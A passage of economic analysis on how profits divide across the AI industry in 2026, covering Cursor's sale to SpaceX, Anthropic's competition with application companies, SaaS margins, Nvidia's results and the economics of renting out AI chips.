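The sale also makes Cursor's future margins hard to interpret. Outsiders can learn little from an application's gross margin when the same company owns the chips, the model and the product, because that company decides what to charge itself for computing. If Cursor has $100 of sales and SpaceX charges its new subsidiary $40 for computing that other customers would rent for $80, Cursor can report a gross margin of 60% instead of 20%, and the computing business looks correspondingly worse.

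### When the supplier sells applications too

Anthropic launched a coding product, Claude Code, in February 2025. According to 鲍, Anthropic executives had privately assured Cursor's leaders that it was more of a research project than a major business. A year after its launch, Claude Code had $2.5 billion of annualized revenue, about $500 million more than Cursor. Futurum Group repeats one venture investor's claim that Anthropic was trying to crowd out Cursor with low prices, a strategy that would make commercial sense in some circumstances.

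Suppose a developer uses tokens with a list price of $100 a month, and Anthropic spends $15 to serve them. Anthropic earns $85 if the developer uses them through Cursor. It earns $45 if the developer buys Claude Code for $60, a price that Cursor couldn't match without losing money. So Anthropic earns $40 less from each developer who would have used Claude through Cursor anyway, and $45 more from each one who would have used another company's model. Undercutting Cursor raises Anthropic's profit if fewer than 53% of the new subscribers would otherwise have used Claude through Cursor.

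That condition would have been hard to meet when Cursor ran mostly on Claude. It became easier as Cursor sent more work to Composer and other cheap models. So Cursor and Anthropic, by trying to protect themselves, each gave the other a better reason to compete.

A provider can also refuse to sell. Anthropic cut off access to its models for Windsurf, another coding start-up, while Windsurf was in takeover talks. Cursor's managers knew about this when they decided to build a model.

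When Anthropic released Claude for Legal, the contract-review company Spellbook could move its model spending to OpenAI more easily than Cursor could, probably because the two companies' customers want different things. Developers often choose a model by name and would notice if Claude disappeared from Cursor. Lawyers mostly care whether the software finds the bad clause, so Spellbook can change models without losing them. An application company has more power over its suppliers when its customers don't know or care which model it uses.

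Spellbook's move solves only part of its problem, because Claude for Legal still competes for the same lawyers and OpenAI could launch its own legal product. But the move does make Anthropic's expansion more costly. At an 85% gross margin, Anthropic loses about $850,000 of gross profit for each $1 million of spending that leaves, and sales of Claude for Legal have to make up that loss.

Most of Anthropic's revenue still comes from tokens. Sacra reports that in the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $26.3 billion from usage and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Anthropic also rents out a ready-made system for running agents, for which it charges $0.08 per hour of active use on top of the tokens. For an agent that works eight hours, that adds 64 cents, the price of 32,000 output tokens from Opus 5.5. A coding agent can easily use more tokens than that in a day, so even when Anthropic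 sells the software around the model, it earns mainly from use of the model.

### Software companies that add AI features

If established software companies pay for models but can't charge customers for them, their gross margins should fall. Margins had not generally fallen by January 2026, when the median for listed SaaS companies was still about 76%.

That median could easily miss a small effect. Suppose a company with a 76% gross margin starts selling AI products with a 45% margin, the average in ICONIQ's survey.

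| AI products' share of revenue | Company's gross margin |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 76% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 30% | 67% |

A company that earns 5% of its revenue from AI loses less than two points of gross margin, and savings on ordinary hosting could hide that loss. Even a large AI product may bring in only a small share of a large company's revenue. NanoBits, summarising Bessemer, reports that established companies such as Intercom, the customer-service software company, have launched AI products with over $100 million of revenue. The January figures must also come mainly from 2025 accounts, before agents that work through long tasks came to dominate model use.

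The trouble has shown up most clearly with agents. In April 2026, Microsoft's GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to paid plans for Copilot, its coding assistant, and tightened limits on existing ones. Joe Binder, a GitHub vice-president quoted by Contrary Research, wrote that "a handful of requests" now commonly cost more than the price of a plan. Copilot had the same problem as Cursor's individual plans, even though it belongs to one of the richest software companies. Anthropic was also testing, on about 2% of new individual subscribers, whether to leave Claude Code out of its $20 plan.

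The usual remedy is to charge by the seat for the software and by use for the AI. Cursor does this for companies, and so does Anthropic, whose self-service business plan costs $20 per seat plus tokens at list price. This passes the risk of heavy use to the customer. It can also make the gross margin look much worse without costing the seller anything:

| | Seat only | Seat plus tokens resold at cost |
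| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue per user | $20 | $50 |
| Cost of revenue | $4 | $34 |
| Gross profit | $16 | $16 |
| Gross margin | 80% | 32% |

The company earns the same $16 from each user in both cases. Aleph found lower margins at companies that price purely by usage, and part of that difference may come from this kind of resale. For an established SaaS company, gross profit per customer is a better measure of whether AI is hurting the business than gross margin is. A fall in gross margin is a problem only if customers are paying less for the software itself or the company is absorbing the cost of the AI.

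### Nvidia

Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, and its operating profit was $77.5 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter, so Nvidia's operating profit was almost three times that.

That comparison exaggerates how much of the customers' money ends up with Nvidia, because the chips are a long-term investment. When a cloud company buys $100 of chips, Nvidia records about $75 of gross profit immediately, but the cloud company spreads the $100 cost over the years it expects to use them. A chip sold in October 2026 may still be in use in 2030. While the industry is expanding this fast, Nvidia's reported profit includes profit on computing that end customers haven't paid for yet and may never need.

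Nvidia's gross margin rose by only 1.4 percentage points, from 73.4% to 74.8%, in a year when its sales doubled. It should have risen more if Nvidia had charged as much as desperate buyers would pay. Nvidia seems to have left some of the gain from the shortage to the companies that got its chips.

Nvidia's gross margin should fall slightly next quarter. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports a company forecast of $130 billion in revenue at a gross margin of 71 to 72%. At the middle of that range, costs would rise by 27% and revenue by 12%, but gross profit would still grow from about $87 billion to $93 billion. The most likely causes of the lower margin are higher prices from Nvidia's suppliers and the cost of starting a new product. Vera Rubin, its newest system, already accounted for $20 billion of sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's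 revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

Nvidia's customers are also becoming more varied. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the quarter, about 70% more than a year earlier. Smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. That reduces Nvidia's dependence on the few customers with enough money to design their own chips. But many of the smaller buyers are less able to absorb losses if the price of renting computing power falls.

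Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, whose website lets developers share and download open-weight models. The theory of complements would predict this, since everyone who runs a free model needs chips.

### Cloud companies

A cloud company's profit on a rented chip depends on the rent, how often the chip is rented out, and how many years it lasts. The table below uses Yuan and Long's price of $350,000 for a server with eight H100s, their electricity cost of $1 an hour, and Spheron's rent of $2.98 per chip-hour. It assumes that customers rent every chip around the clock.

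| Useful life of the server | Cost per chip-hour | Gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | $2.62 | 12% |
| 4 years | $1.37 | 54% |
| 6 years | $0.96 | 68% |

A cloud company's margin on renting out AI chips can look as low as a grocer's or as high as a software company's, depending on how long the chips are assumed to last. At the $6.16 that CoreWeave charged, even a two-year life would give a margin of 57%. This calculation overstates the margin because it leaves out buildings, networking, staff and interest, and assumes the rent stays constant as the chip ages. However, the biggest companies pay less for hardware, which raises their margins.

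Shortages have made owning computers very profitable for some companies. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter. That revenue came from computing leases, Cursor and Grok, and the article mentions reported deals with Anthropic and Google. SpaceX owned Cursor for only the second half of the quarter, so at $4 billion in revenue a year, Cursor can have added only about $500 million. Leases and Grok must have brought in most of the rest.

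xAI had looked like one of the weakest model providers. In 2025 it had $3.2 billion of revenue and spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings. Its computers turned out to be worth a great deal to competitors with better models and too few chips. In the same quarter that SpaceX reported its first operating profit as a listed company, Anthropic reported a loss and blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term computing for part of it. The accounts don't show how much of that $5 billion, if any, went to SpaceX.

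The large cloud companies have further ways to profit from models. They keep a share of the revenue when they resell models, and some own part of the providers. In April 2026 Amazon committed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon gains from cloud fees, resale and its shares if Anthropic's models do well, but it could lose cloud revenue and the value of its shares at the same time if they do badly.

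Microsoft's new agreement with OpenAI, made the same spring, shifted some revenue from OpenAI to Microsoft's cloud business. According to The Information, Microsoft no longer has to give OpenAI 20% of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models on its own cloud. In return, Microsoft lost its exclusive right to sell those models, so OpenAI can also sell them through Microsoft's competitors. Whether Microsoft gains overall depends on how many customers it loses to those competitors.

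### How long computing stays scarce

One explanation for this is that models and applications are easy to copy but chips, electricity and data centres are scarce, so whoever owns those scarce resources keeps the profit. The events of 2026 fit this explanation well. Nvidia turned two-thirds of its revenue into operating profit. Anthropic paid a premium for computing, Cursor sold itself to a company with plenty of computing capacity, and GitHub turned away paying customers because serving them cost too much.

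The standard reply is that high profits attract supply. Nvidia sold twice as much as a year earlier, and its commitments to its own suppliers rose in one quarter from $279 billion to $390 billion. The new total is more than three years of its costs at the third-quarter rate. Customers are also looking for alternatives to Nvidia. Anthropic has committed more than $160 billion for Google's chips and has a 15-person team working on its own chip. A team that small won't threaten Nvidia soon, but even the possibility of an alternative can help Anthropic negotiate on price.

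Demand for chips can also drop suddenly without anyone using AI less. Suppose cloud companies own 100 chips, a fifth of which wear out each year, and they want to double the number. They must buy 120: 100 to expand and 20 as replacements. If they then decide that 200 is enough, they need only 40 replacements the next year, so the chipmaker's sales fall by two-thirds. To sustain its present profits, Nvidia needs the use of computing to keep growing, not just stay high.

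AI computing capacity is scarce because there are too few working data centres and too few companies that can make chips as good as Nvidia's. New construction can end the data-centre shortage, but the lack of rivals to Nvidia could last much longer. If only the data-centre shortage ends, rents for computing capacity should fall first, and the cloud companies that bought at peak prices will suffer most. Nvidia could keep a high margin on fewer sales. Its margin would come under serious pressure only if Google's chips, or another company's, became a good substitute for most buyers. Nvidia's stable gross margin over the past year suggests that the lack of rivals affects its pricing more than the data-centre shortage does.

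Model providers wouldn't necessarily profit from cheaper computing. Where their models are close substitutes, they would have to pass the savings on to customers. Their long-term computing contracts would also commit them to prices agreed during a shortage. Application companies that buy tokens as needed have no such commitments, so they would get lower prices immediately. But competitors, including the model providers, could force them to pass those savings on to their own customers.
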